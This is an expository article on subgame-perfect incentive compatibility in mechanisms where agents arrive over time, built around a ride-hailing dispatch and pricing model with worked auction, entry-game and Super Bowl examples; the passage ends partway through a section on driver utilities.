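# Subgame-perfect incentive compatibility in mechanisms where agents arrive and act over time

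## Background: mechanisms, games over time and subgames

Subgame-perfect incentive compatibility is a property of rules for dealing repeatedly with the same people, as when a ride-hailing platform proposes a new trip to each free driver every few minutes. The rules have this property if, at every point the process could reach, each person does best by doing as asked, provided that the others also do as asked from then on. This includes points reached only because somebody refused earlier. The term "subgame-perfect" comes from game theory, and "incentive compatibility" comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules when the people under them pursue their own interests.

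### Mechanisms, types and strategies

A mechanism is a set of rules, fixed in advance, that turns what people report and do into outcomes and payments. Auctions, voting rules and the software that matches drivers to riders are all mechanisms. Leonid Hurwicz, who started the field in 1960, described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, compares a mechanism to a machine that compiles and processes these messages.

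The people in a mechanism, called agents, usually each know something the designer does not, such as what an object is worth to them. Economists call this private information an agent's type. Some authors also use the word for information that the designer also has. In *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms*, Ma, Fang and Parkes (2018) define a driver's type by where and when she can start work, when she plans to stop, and whether she is already on the platform, and they assume that the platform has all this information.

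An agent's utility is what she tries to maximize. In most of this literature, it is value plus or minus money. A buyer who gets an object worth v to her and pays p has utility v − p, and a driver's utility is the payments she receives minus her costs of driving. Over several periods, an agent's utility is the sum of her utilities in each period, sometimes with later periods discounted. Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic mechanism design*, writes the total as Σ δᵗ⁻¹(v(θₜ, aₜ) − zₜ), where θₜ is the agent's type in period t, aₜ the decision in that period, zₜ her payment, and δ a discount factor between 0 and 1.

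A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what an agent would do after every history, meaning everything that could have happened so far, including events she never expects. A list of strategies, one for each agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. A dominant strategy meets the stricter condition of being best for the agent whatever the others do, so she doesn't need to predict their behavior.

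### A sealed-bid auction in which truth is dominant

The standard example of a dominant strategy comes from Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Several bidders each submit one sealed bid for a single object. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives an example in which the winner bids 10 and pays 8, the highest losing bid.

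Bidding truthfully here means bidding exactly what the object is worth to the bidder. Suppose a bidder values it at 10 and the highest rival bid is 8. If she bids 10, she wins and gains 2. Any other bid above 8 gives the same result, because her own bid does not set the price. If she bids 7, she loses the object and gains nothing. Now suppose the highest rival bid is 12. If she bids 10, she loses the object but pays nothing, while if she bids 13, she wins at a price of 12 and loses 2. Her bid only decides whether she wins, and a truthful bid wins exactly when the object is worth more to her than the price. As long as bidders do not collude, she does not need to predict what the others will bid.

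Under the more common rule, the winner instead pays her own bid. A truthful bid then guarantees a gain of zero, so every bidder bids below her value, by an amount that depends on her rivals. For N bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Vickrey found that in equilibrium each bids (N − 1)/N of her value. With two bidders that is one half, so a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.4. This equilibrium strategy is not dominant, because if she knew that her rival never bid above 0.25, she would do better to bid 0.25 herself.

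### Games over time, and a threat nobody would carry out

A sealed-bid auction is over in one step. When players move in sequence, game theorists draw the game in extensive form, as a tree. Each branching point shows who moves, what she can choose and what she knows, and the end of each path through the tree shows the payoffs. The path from the root to a branching point is the history at that point.

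A two-move example shows a weakness of Nash equilibrium in such games. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes a firm deciding whether to enter a market monopolized by an incumbent. If it enters, the incumbent can either collude with it or fight it by cutting prices drastically. The market yields 300 at the monopoly price, 100 when two firms share it, and nothing in a price war. Entry costs 10.

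| Course of play | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 300 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent colludes | 40 | 50 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −10 | 0 |

There are two Nash equilibria in which neither firm randomizes. In the first, the entrant enters and the incumbent colludes. In the second, the incumbent plans to fight any entry and the entrant stays out. The second is an equilibrium because neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan. Entering would bring the entrant −10 instead of 0, and while the entrant stays out, the incumbent collects 300 whatever it plans to do after entry. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get 0 from fighting and 50 from colluding, so it would not fight. The second equilibrium therefore rests on a threat that the incumbent would not carry out. Nash equilibrium allows this because it does not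 require a plan to be optimal at points in the game that are never reached.

A subgame is the part of a game that starts at a point where every player knows exactly what has happened so far, together with everything that can follow. The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the incumbent's choice after entry. A subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) is a profile of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames that are reached only if somebody deviates. The incumbent's plan to fight is not a Nash equilibrium in the second subgame, so entry followed by collusion is the only SPE. In a short game, one can find an SPE by working backwards, first finding the last mover's best choice and then the earlier mover's best choice given that one.

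The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame-perfect equilibrium in 1965, in a study of an oligopoly whose customers respond slowly to prices, and at first called such equilibria "perfect". Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, judged that name premature. He renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a stricter one, which also requires strategies to hold up when players occasionally make mistakes. Every perfect equilibrium in the new sense is subgame perfect, but the reverse is not always true. Selten also pointed out that subgame perfection cannot be checked from the normal form, which lists only strategies and payoffs and leaves out the order of moves. When Selten shared the Nobel economics prize in 1994, Mäler, in *Award ceremony speech*, credited him with excluding equilibria that depend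 on empty threats and empty promises.

Subgames that nobody plans to reach also matter in practice because people make mistakes. Rasmusen notes that if there is even a small chance that the entrant comes in by mistake, the incumbent strictly prefers a plan to collude. Drivers take wrong turns and misjudge traffic, and a platform's rules have to work after these mistakes too.

The threat to fight would be credible if the incumbent could bind itself before the entrant moved, and then it would never need to fight. Rasmusen recommends modelling such a commitment explicitly, as an extra move at the start of the game. A mechanism designer is in roughly this position, because she publishes the rules before anyone acts and is assumed to keep to them. The agents have made no such commitment, so their plans must form an equilibrium in every subgame.

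### Reports and actions

In a mechanism, an agent may have to report what she knows, take an action, or both. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, separates these tasks by imagining a trustworthy mediator. Each person tells the mediator in confidence what she knows, and the mediator then recommends an action to each. People can lie in their reports and disobey the recommendations. Getting honest reports is the problem of adverse selection, and getting people to carry out actions that are hard to monitor is the problem of moral hazard. The plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for everybody to be honest and obedient.

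Definitions of incentive compatibility differ in the kind of equilibrium they require. In presenting Hurwicz's 1972 notion, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences takes it to mean that telling the truth is a dominant strategy, whereas Myerson requires only that honesty be the best policy for someone who expects the others to be honest. Writers therefore often add a prefix, such as "dominant-strategy" or "subgame-perfect", to specify which test the honest or obedient strategy has to pass.

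In a second-price auction, participants only submit bids, and the rules then determine who gets the object and at what price. In Ma and colleagues' model of ride-hailing, by contrast, drivers report nothing, because the platform already has all the information and sees everything they do. The platform sends a driver a dispatch, which is a proposed action with a payment attached, such as picking up a certain rider or driving empty to another district. If she refuses, she gets no payment for that period, but she pays no fine and keeps her place on the platform. The difficulty therefore differs somewhat from Myerson's moral hazard, in which the action is hard to observe. The platform can observe a refusal but has given up the right to punish it, so it can influence drivers only through the terms of its offers.

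### What changes when agents come and go

Yoon divides research on mechanisms over time into two strands, one with a fixed set of agents whose private information changes and one with a changing population whose private information stays fixed. Ride-hailing belongs to the second, since drivers start and stop work at different times and each rider wants one trip at one moment. The mechanism must therefore make decisions before some of the people they affect have arrived. For example, a driver who leaves a stadium with a passenger ten minutes before a match ends will not be there when the crowd comes out, so a platform that considers only the riders now waiting will set the price of that trip too low.

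Incentives also change, even when the rule in each period works well by itself. Vickrey considered two identical items sold one after the other to bidders who each want only one. If both sales use the second-price rule, bidding one's true value is still best in the second sale but not in the first, because a bidder who loses the first has another chance and may pay less. With N bidders and values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium bid in the first sale is (N − 2)/(N − 1) of the bidder's value, so three bidders would each bid half their value.

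Timing also affects what agents know when they speak. Myerson works through a sale in which the object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, with even odds and independent draws. The mediator uses this plan:

- If the reports are 0 and 100, they trade at 50.
- If the reports are 0 and 20, they trade with probability 5/6 at a price of 20.
- If the reports are 80 and 100, they trade with probability 5/6 at a price of 80.
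- If the reports are 80 and 20, they do not trade.

A seller whose true value is 0 expects ½ × 5/6 × 20 + ½ × 50, or about 33.3, if she reports it honestly. If she claims 80, she expects ½ × 5/6 × 80, which is also about 33.3, so she has no reason to lie. But this holds only if she does not know the buyer's report. If she first learns that the buyer reported 100, she expects 50 from reporting honestly and 5/6 × 80, or about 66.7, from claiming 80. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium under this plan when people report without seeing each other's reports, but not when they report in turn and can see earlier reports.

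Actions raise a further problem because an early move can change the terms offered later. Ma and colleagues give an example with two districts, A and B, two drivers, and driving costs of zero. At the start, the platform plans for one driver to serve a rider in B in the next period and for the other to serve a rider in A, each at a price of 5. Suppose the platform recalculates in every period and always picks the lowest prices that balance supply and demand. If both drivers follow the plan, B has one driver and one rider in the next period, so nobody is competing for the car and the price there drops to 0. If the driver meant for B goes to A instead, both drivers find riders in A and the lowest balancing price there is 4, so she earns 4 rather than the 0 she would have earned by following the plan.

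## What subgame-perfect incentive compatibility requires

In the two-district example, a driver gained 4 by ignoring her dispatch and driving to the other district. Subgame-perfect incentive compatibility (SPIC) rules out such gains after every history.

### The definition

Ma and colleagues define subgame-perfect incentive compatibility for a platform that plans over a fixed number of periods, from time 0 to time T, and sends every free driver a dispatch in each period. A history hₜ records each driver's location and action at every time before t, and her location at t. A free driver can take her dispatch, stay where she is, drive empty to any place she can reach before time T, or leave the platform. She cannot pick up a rider the platform has not assigned to her.

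Write σᵢ for a strategy of driver i, σᵢ* for the strategy of following every dispatch, and σ₋ᵢ* for the other drivers all following every dispatch. Let Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ | hₜ) be driver i's payments minus her costs from time t to the end, starting from history hₜ. The mechanism is SPIC if

Uᵢ(σᵢ*, σ₋ᵢ* | hₜ) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ* | hₜ)

for every set of riders and drivers, every time t, every history hₜ, every driver i and every alternative strategy σᵢ.

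The inequality has to hold for every set of riders and drivers, so one counterexample shows that a mechanism is not SPIC. The two-district example is a counterexample for the platform that recalculates the lowest balancing prices in every period.

The histories include some that would not arise if every driver followed dispatches. Even if one driver has gone to the wrong district, another has gone home early and a third has refused twice, every driver still at work must do best by following dispatches from then on. Ma and colleagues have in mind histories that result from wrong predictions, drivers' mistakes and preferences that the model leaves out.

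Only utility from time t onward counts. If a driver has just earned 50 on an airport trip, she keeps that money whatever she does next, so it gives her no reason to accept a bad dispatch afterwards. Each dispatch must be worth accepting for the utility that it and later periods will bring.

The alternative strategies include multi-period plans, such as refusing now, driving to the stadium, refusing again and then accepting a trip when the match ends. The inequality is weak, so a mechanism can be SPIC even if a driver would do equally well by refusing. It can also be SPIC if drivers refuse in other equilibria.

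The most debatable assumption is that driver i expects the other drivers to follow every dispatch from now on, however many they have refused in the past. (Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility drops this assumption.) Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, discuss the same difficulty in the chain-store game, where a chain faces one potential competitor after another in a series of cities. In each city the chain gets 5 if nobody enters, 2 if it cooperates with an entrant and 0 if it fights. Backward induction from the last city gives a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every competitor enters and the chain always cooperates. A competitor who has watched the chain fight ten entrants in a row must therefore still expect it to cooperate with the eleventh. Osborne and Rubinstein find this hard to believe when there are many cities. Similarly,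 a driver who has seen a colleague refuse six dispatches in a row must expect her to accept the seventh. That expectation is reasonable if the refusals were accidents, but much less so if she refuses habitually.

Ma and colleagues call the strategy of always following dispatches "straightforward". Robin Farquharson's *Theory of Voting* (1969) used the word for a voter who has one strategy that is best whatever the others do, and in 1973 Allan Gibbard applied it to voting systems in which every voter always has such a strategy. Auction theorists later loosened the meaning. In Paul Milgrom's 2000 work on spectrum auctions, a bidder bids straightforwardly if in each round she bids for whatever she would most like to buy at the current prices, even though this is not always her best strategy. Ma and colleagues also use the word for a way of behaving, and whether that behavior is optimal depends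 on the mechanism.

### A driver with two dispatches

A small example shows how SPIC differs from Nash equilibrium. Suppose a driver works for two periods and nets 4 in each if she accepts both dispatches. If she refuses the first, the platform offers her a trip in period 2 that pays 5 but costs her 6, for a net of −1. She nets 0 in any period in which she refuses a dispatch.

| Period 1 | Period 2 | Total utility |
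|---|---|---|
| Follow | Follow | 8 |
| Follow | Refuse | 4 |
| Refuse | Follow | −1 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0 |

With a single driver, a Nash equilibrium is a plan that earns her the most in total. Following every dispatch earns her 8 and no other plan earns more than 4, so following is a Nash equilibrium. But the mechanism is not SPIC, because if she has refused the first dispatch, perhaps after misreading her screen, she would lose 1 by taking the second. She will therefore refuse the second too, leaving a rider without a car.

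Now suppose the platform pays 7 for that trip instead of 5. The trip then nets her 1, so she would take it. She still has no reason to refuse the first dispatch, since refusing would leave her with 1 instead of 8. The mechanism is therefore SPIC.

More generally, let x be her net gain from accepting the offer that follows a refusal. If x is below 0, she will refuse that offer. If x is above 8, she will refuse the first dispatch to get it. The mechanism is SPIC for any x from 0 to 8. The platform in the two-district example failed because the terms it offered after a deviation were too good.

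### Checking one deviation at a time

Checking every alternative strategy directly takes many comparisons. A driver with three options in each of six periods has 3⁶, or 729, possible courses of action from the start alone, and the comparison has to be repeated at every later history. The single-deviation principle makes this easier. Osborne and Rubinstein prove a version for games with a finite horizon, in which a strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player, at any history where she moves, can gain by changing only her action there and then returning to her strategy. Ma and colleagues use the principle to prove their main theorem.

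For dispatches, the principle gives a compact test. Let Vᵢ(h) be driver i's utility from history h to the end if everybody, herself included, follows from there. Let a be any action other than her dispatch, c(a) its cost to her, and (h, a) the history that results if she takes it while the others follow. The mechanism is SPIC if and only if

Vᵢ(h) ≥ Vᵢ(h, a) − c(a)

for every history, driver and action. The right-hand side contains no payment for the current period, because a driver who refuses gets none. What she gains or loses by refusing therefore depends on her costs and on the platform's own plan for the situation that her refusal creates.

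Because this test covers every history, it also detects cases in which two refusals are profitable together but the first alone is not. Suppose a driver who follows every dispatch nets 1 in each of three periods. If she refuses only the first dispatch, the platform sends her to a quiet suburb, and she nets 0 in total instead of 3. If she also refuses the dispatch to the suburb, she is at the stadium in period 3 and gets a trip that nets 5. The inequality therefore fails at the history after the first refusal, where she nets 0 by following and 5 by refusing once more.

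The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a player has a profitable deviation from some history on. Of all her profitable deviations from that history, take one that departs from the prescribed strategy at the fewest points. At the last of these points, she changes one action and then follows the prescribed strategy. If that change brought no gain, she could drop it and still have a profitable deviation with fewer departures, which contradicts the choice of a deviation with the fewest. So the last change is a profitable single deviation.

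Osborne and Rubinstein prove this for games in which one player moves at a time, but drivers all choose at once. The difference does not matter because, as Ray points out in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, each player faces an ordinary maximization problem once the other players' strategies are fixed. Ray traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, which deals with a single decision maker.

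With an infinite horizon there may be no last departure, and the principle can fail. Suppose an agent gets 1 if she refuses in every period forever and 0 otherwise, and her strategy is always to follow. She gains nothing by refusing once, or a million times, but she would gain by refusing forever. Ray shows that the principle still holds under two conditions:

- Events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the total payoff.
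- If one course of events is at least as good as another overall, it is also at least as good when one counts only from the point where they part.

Both conditions hold if the total is a discounted sum of bounded utilities. With a discount factor of 0.9 and utility of at most 10 per period, everything after the first hundred periods adds less than 0.003 to the total. A profitable deviation then remains profitable if the player returns to the prescribed strategy after enough periods, so the finite argument applies. Ma and colleagues do not need this extension because their platform plans over a finite horizon, which is about half an hour with T = 6 and periods of about five minutes.

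### Firing and shutting down

SPIC by itself is easy to achieve. Ma and colleagues point out that a platform could fire any driver who deviates and leave everyone else's plan unchanged. It could also threaten to stop all dispatches and payments as soon as one driver deviates.

Suppose the platform wants a driver to make a trip that loses her 3 in period 1 and then one that nets her 4 in period 2. If she can refuse the first trip and still get the second, she will, and she earns 4 instead of 1. If the platform fires her for refusing, she earns 0 by refusing and 1 by making both trips, so she takes the first trip. After firing her, the platform offers her nothing more, so she has nothing to gain by disobeying then either, and the mechanism is SPIC.

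In the single-deviation test, firing makes Vᵢ(h, a) zero for every refusal. If leaving costs nothing, the driver complies as long as the rest of her plan is worth at least zero to her. The platform can therefore underpay for some trips and send drivers away from the stadium just before the match ends, as long as it makes up for this later.

Shutting down deters a driver from refusing in the same way, but it also punishes everyone else. If one driver takes a wrong turn, the platform stops serving the whole city for the rest of the planning horizon. The definition also holds after a shutdown, because no driver can gain by disobeying a platform that has stopped paying.

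Subgame-perfect incentive compatibility doesn't test whether a mechanism's designer would want to carry out her threats, because she isn't a player. The incumbent in the entry game was a player, which is why subgame perfection ruled out its threat. If the platform were a player that cared about its revenue, subgame perfection would also rule out its threat to shut down, because after a single refusal it would earn more by carrying on. A threat to fire one driver is easier to believe, since a platform with plenty of idle drivers would lose little by doing it.

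### Temporal consistency

Ma and colleagues rule out both threats with a second requirement, temporal consistency. If a driver deviates at time t − 1, the new plan must match the one the platform would make if the planning horizon began at time t. The platform plans for the drivers where they now are, including those in transit or due to start work later, and for the riders whose trips have not yet begun. It leaves out drivers who have already left and ignores who refused what and how often.

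Temporal consistency means that if two histories both end in a refusal and leave all the drivers in the same situation at the same time, the platform must follow the same plan after both. A driver who is at the station because she ignored her dispatch gets the offers she would have got if she had just started work there. The model already excludes immediate fines, and this rule prevents the platform from punishing her later.

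If a driver starting afresh in period 2 would be offered the trip that nets 4, subgame-perfect incentive compatibility requires the platform to offer it also to the driver who refused the losing trip. She will then refuse the losing trip unless its pay at least covers its cost, so the platform has to pay her 3 more for it.

The same reasoning applies when a trip takes a driver away from a good location. Suppose a driver at the stadium can expect to earn 30 later if she waits there at no cost, but only 5 afterward if she first takes a rider to a quiet suburb. Under temporal consistency the platform cannot threaten her, so the price has to be high enough to net her at least 25 and make the trip worthwhile.

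### What the ban on penalties costs

Ma and colleagues defend the ban mainly by arguing that drivers value choosing when and where to work. They cite Chen et al. (2019), who found that this flexibility substantially increases both the number of drivers and what drivers gain from the work.

Mistakes are another reason. In the model, a firing rule does no harm, because drivers who follow every dispatch never trigger it. In practice, suppose each driver gets 100 dispatches a week and has an independent 1% chance of accidentally missing any one of them. Her chance of getting through the week without a miss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a platform that fired drivers after one miss would lose almost two-thirds of them every week. A more lenient rule would fire fewer drivers, but they could then refuse a few dispatches without risk.

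The argument for penalties is strongest when the platform does not know what a job costs the worker. In *Dynamic Reward Design*, Liu (2026) gives the example of a worker whose cost of coming to work is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10 and is known only to him. A wage of $5 brings him in on half of all days, and the employer would have to pay $10 to be sure of him. If the employer first takes a $100 deposit, which the worker loses if he stays at home, he will come in even when it costs him $10. A $5 wage is enough to make him accept this arrangement because it covers his average cost, so the deposit, or bond, halves the wage needed to guarantee attendance.

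Many workers cannot or will not pay a deposit, so Liu studies what an employer can do if payments must never be negative. The employer can hold back pay that the worker has already earned, which then acts as a deposit. In one three-period example, the worker's costs are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2, and a period of work is worth 2 to the employer. Paying 1.5 for each period worked gives the employer an expected profit of 0.75. The best contract raises this to 1.01 by paying 4.82 for work in all three periods, 2.76 for the last two and 1.14 for the last alone. It pays nothing for any other pattern, such as working, taking a period off and working again. Liu compares this with Uber's bonus for consecutive trips, which drivers lose if they reject a trip or go offline in between.

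Liu assumes that the employer ends the relationship and withholds all further pay after any deviation, and treats this as a harmless simplification. Ma and colleagues designed temporal consistency to exclude such a rule. The two models differ in what the designer knows. Ma and colleagues' platform knows every driver's costs, which are the same for everybody on a given trip, so it can set prices that make drivers follow its instructions without any penalty. Their STP mechanism does this and also maximizes welfare, so excluding the rule does not reduce welfare in that model. Liu's employer does not know the worker's cost on a given day, and a wage high enough for the day with the highest cost is higher than necessary on all the others.

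Actual drivers are probably closer to Liu's worker in this respect. According to Ma and colleagues, Chen and others found that the lowest pay drivers will accept varies significantly over time. This variation makes bonds and deferred pay more useful to a platform, but also makes the freedom to refuse more valuable to drivers. Liu assumes that work is always worth at least what it costs, so making people work on their worst days wastes nothing. But if a trip is worth 6 to the rider and would cost the driver 10 that evening, a driver who takes it to avoid losing her deposit creates a loss of 4. The case for bonds is therefore good where nearly every job is worth doing, but it weakens as good reasons to refuse become more common.

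Ma and colleagues also argue that penalties for cancelling do not work, because drivers can go offline or avoid certain places and times. This is a good objection to fines but a less convincing one to deferred pay, since a driver who goes offline during a streak of trips also loses Uber's bonus.

Relational contracts, a further alternative, are informal agreements that both sides keep because they want the relationship to continue. Ma and colleagues cite Levin (2003), in which an employer enforces such a contract by threatening to end the relationship after poor performance. Here the employer is also a player, so its threats and promises have to pass the test that SPIC leaves out. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) note that contract terms without legal force are carried out only if both parties wish it, though this does not make them worthless. Watson (2021) observes in *Theoretical Foundations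 of Relational Incentive Contracts* that almost all contracts in practice rely on a mixture of outside enforcement and self-enforcement.

What a relational contract can achieve depends on the value of the relationship, which limits the payments that each side can credibly promise (Halac 2012). Suppose a platform earns 10 a week from a driver and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 a week. Its future earnings from her are worth 90 today, so it would rather lose her than pay a promised bonus of more than 90. The driver faces a similar limit, because dismissal costs her only what she would have earned above her next-best option. If she can switch to a rival app the same evening, or was about to stop driving anyway, the threat of dismissal gives her little reason to accept a bad trip.

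## A model of dispatch, and the prices that support a plan

Without fines or dismissal, a platform has to rely on its prices. The prices of different trips have to be consistent with one another, because every trip leaves a driver at a different place, a later time, or both. Ma and colleagues work out how to set such prices in a model that a computer can solve exactly.

### Places, times and costs

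Time runs in steps from 0 to T, and the city has a finite number of locations. A trip has an origin, a destination and a starting time, and lasts a whole number of periods. Waiting in one place counts as a trip of one period. A driver who drops off a rider can pick up another at the same place and time.

Drivers become available at different places and times, and all are willing to work until time T. Some are already working, perhaps finishing an earlier trip. Others, such as a parent who could drive after dropping off a child at school, have yet to decide whether to start. A given trip costs every driver the same amount in time, fuel and wear. A driver who is already working and stops before T also bears a one-time exit cost, which represents other work she has passed up. A driver who never starts bears no cost.

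Each rider wants one trip at one time and has a value for it. Riders are impatient and do not wait for a later car or walk to another pick-up point. They also pay a base amount that compensates the driver for the extra trouble of having a passenger. Values and prices in the model are measured on top of this base amount. In the model, carrying a rider therefore costs a driver no more than driving the same route empty, and a rider whose price is 0 still pays the base amount.

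The platform and the drivers know all of this in advance, including which riders will want a car later and how much each will value the ride. As before, a driver who refuses a dispatch is neither paid nor fined. The platform aims to maximize welfare, which is the total value of the rides it provides minus the drivers' costs.

### Pricing one place and one moment at a time

As a baseline, Ma and colleagues take a platform that ignores future periods. At each location it ranks the waiting riders by surplus per period, (v − c)/δ, where v is the rider's value, c the trip's cost and δ its length in periods. It assigns the available drivers to the highest-ranked riders whose surplus is not negative. The platform then picks a rate ρ between the surplus per period of the lowest-ranked rider who gets a car and that of the highest-ranked rider who does not, and charges δρ + c. If there are drivers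 to spare, the rate is 0. Ma and colleagues call this myopic pricing. Like the "surge" pricing of many real platforms, its rate depends on where a trip starts but not on where it ends.

The main example is the end of a Super Bowl game. The stadium is at C. Location B is one period from both A and C, which are two periods apart. Each period lasts 10 minutes. Time 0 is 9:50pm, the game ends at 10:00 and the planning horizon ends at 10:20. Driving or waiting costs 10 per period, and exiting early costs 5 for each remaining period. Drivers 1 and 2 start at the stadium and driver 3 starts at B, all at 9:50. There are nine riders.

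| Trip | Start | Riders' values | Lowest myopic price |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | 9:50 | 20, 30 | 10 |
| B to C | 9:50 | 10 | 10 |
| B to A | 9:50 | 20 | 10 |
| Within B | 10:00 | 20 | 10 |
| C to B | 10:00 | 100 | 100 |
| C to A | 10:00 | 100, 90, 80 | 200 |

At 9:50 the myopic platform has two riders and two drivers at the stadium, so it sends both drivers to B. It sends driver 3 to A. At 10:00 driver 1 carries the rider within B, while drivers 2 and 3 have nobody to pick up and go home. Four riders at the stadium, with values of 80 to 100, find no cars. The four rides provided are worth 90, the trips cost 40 and the early exits cost 25, so welfare is 25.

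Driver 1 earns at most 5 by following her dispatches. Her first fare is at most 20, because the rider she carries would not pay more, and her second is 10, because B has more drivers than riders. Her trips cost 20 in total and exiting costs 5. If she waits at the stadium instead, the platform assigns her at 10:00 to the rider with the highest surplus per period, who wants to go to B. Among the riders still without a car, the highest surplus per period is (100 − 20)/2 = 40, so the fare to B is at least 40 + 10 = 50. After costs of 10 for waiting, 10 for the trip and 5 for exiting, she earns at least 25.

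Her refusal also raises welfare from 25 to 100. One rider loses a trip worth 20 at 9:50, but another gets a trip worth 100 at 10:00, and driver 2 can take over the trip within B. Under prices like these, refusing is a sensible response to a bad plan. According to Ma and colleagues, many real drivers near stadiums likewise decline trips or go offline to wait for the end of a game.

The loss from myopic pricing has no upper limit. If the riders leaving the game valued their trips ten times as much, the platform would still send every driver away from the stadium at 9:50, and welfare would still be 25.

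### Plans and competitive equilibrium

A plan specifies each driver's path until time T, the riders she picks up along the way, and all payments. Ma and colleagues look for plans with anonymous trip prices. Every rider on a given trip at a given time then pays the same price, and the whole price goes to the driver. (Letting the platform keep a fixed share of the drivers' surplus would not change their results.)

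Such a plan is a competitive equilibrium plan if it meets two conditions:

- Every rider who values her trip at more than its price gets a car, and no rider who values it at less than the price gets one.
- Every driver's path earns her at least as much as any other path open to her would if she could collect the price of every trip along it.

The condition on drivers is stricter than necessary to prevent refusals. A driver who leaves her path cannot really collect those prices, because the platform decides which riders she may pick up. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, prices could therefore give drivers the right incentives without forming a competitive equilibrium.

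A small example from their paper shows how the conditions limit prices. One driver has not yet started work but could do so at A at time 0. The horizon ends at time 2, and driving costs 2 per period. Two riders want one-period trips within A. The first values a trip at time 0 at 5, and the second values a trip at time 1 at 6. A third rider values a two-period trip from A to B at time 0 at 8. The driver can create welfare of 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 by carrying the first two riders, or 8 − 4 = 4 by carrying the third.

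In equilibrium the driver carries the first two riders. The price to B must be at least 8, or the third rider would also be entitled to a car. The two fares within A must add up to at least 8, or the driver would prefer the trip to B, and they cannot exceed 5 and 6 respectively. Her utility can therefore be anything from 4 to 7. Fares of 5 and 3 leave her with 4, as do fares of 2 and 6.

### Planning as a flow problem

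With more drivers and locations, comparing paths one by one soon becomes impossible. If there are ten locations, all one period apart, a driver who works for six periods has 10⁶, or a million, possible paths. Ma and colleagues avoid this by treating drivers as a flow through a network. Each node of the network is a place at a particular time, such as the stadium at 10:00, and three kinds of links connect the nodes:

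- A rider's trip is a link that at most one driver can use, at a cost of c − v.
- An empty trip is a link that any number of drivers can use, at a cost of c each.
- An exit is a link from any node to a common end point, and its cost is the exit cost.

Each driver adds one unit of flow at the node where she becomes available, and all flow finishes at the end point. A driver who has not started work also has a free link straight to the end point. The total cost of a flow is the drivers' costs minus the riders' values, so the cheapest flow gives the highest welfare. For ten locations and six periods, the network has 600 possible empty trips, plus one link for each rider and the links for starting and exiting. Standard minimum-cost flow algorithms can solve such problems efficiently.

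Those algorithms rely on linear programming, which allows fractions, so a solution might send half a driver to the stadium and half to the suburbs. But a flow problem like this one always has an optimal solution in whole numbers. Ma and colleagues derive this from a property of the flow equations called total unimodularity, but it can also be shown directly. If an optimal flow sends a fraction along some link, then another link at each end must also carry a fraction, because the net flow at each node is a whole number. Following these fractional links from node to node eventually closes a loop.

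We can shift a little flow around the loop by adding to the links that point one way and subtracting from those that point the other way. Costs are proportional to flow, so if a shift in one direction raised the total cost, the opposite shift would lower it. That cannot happen at an optimum, so the shift leaves the total cost unchanged. We can therefore keep shifting until the flow on some link in the loop is a whole number, then repeat the procedure until no fractions remain.

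This result depends on assumptions about drivers and riders. If drivers' costs differ, some drivers leave before the horizon ends, or riders are willing to wait, the problem may no longer be a flow problem, and suitable anonymous prices may not exist.

### Where the prices come from

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint in the first. Each variable measures how much the best achievable total would rise if its constraint were slightly looser. In the planning problem, one constraint is that no trip can carry more riders than there are cars making it. The dual variable for that constraint is the value of one more car on the trip, and it serves as the trip's price.

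The dual also has a variable πᵢ for each driver i and a variable uⱼ for each rider j. The task is to choose the prices, the πᵢ and the uⱼ so as to minimize

Σᵢ πᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼ

subject to

πᵢ ≥ (sum of the prices along a path) − (cost of the path), for every path open to driver i,

uⱼ ≥ vⱼ − (price of rider j's trip), for every rider j,

with no price and no uⱼ below 0.

The first constraint makes πᵢ at least what driver i could earn on her best path. At the optimum, the planning problem and its dual have the same value, so each driver earns exactly πᵢ on her planned path, and each rider with a car gets exactly her value minus the price. A rider without a car gets 0, and any trip that a driver makes empty has a price of 0. The plan and prices therefore satisfy both conditions for a competitive equilibrium, with driver utilities πᵢ and rider utilities uⱼ.

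Ma and colleagues' welfare theorem states that a set of dispatches maximizes welfare if and only if there are anonymous trip prices that make it a competitive equilibrium plan. An equilibrium plan maximizes welfare because payments from riders to drivers cancel out, so welfare equals the sum of everyone's utilities. At the equilibrium prices, each person already has the best outcome available. Any other plan, evaluated at those prices, would give nobody more utility, so its welfare cannot be higher.

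Equilibrium plans are also fair in some respects. Two drivers who start in the same position earn the same, and no rider prefers the outcome of another rider requesting the same trip. No group of riders and drivers could do better by making a separate plan. Myopic pricing lacks this last property in the Super Bowl example. Driver 2 earns at most 0, and the rider who values the trip from C to A at 80 gets no car. If the driver waited for that rider, the two of them would have 80 − 30 = 50 to share.

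### The lowest and highest utilities

In the small case with one driver, equilibrium prices left her utility anywhere between 4 and 7. The lower end is the welfare that a second driver at A would add by carrying the third rider, 8 − 4 = 4. The upper end is the welfare that would be lost without the only driver.

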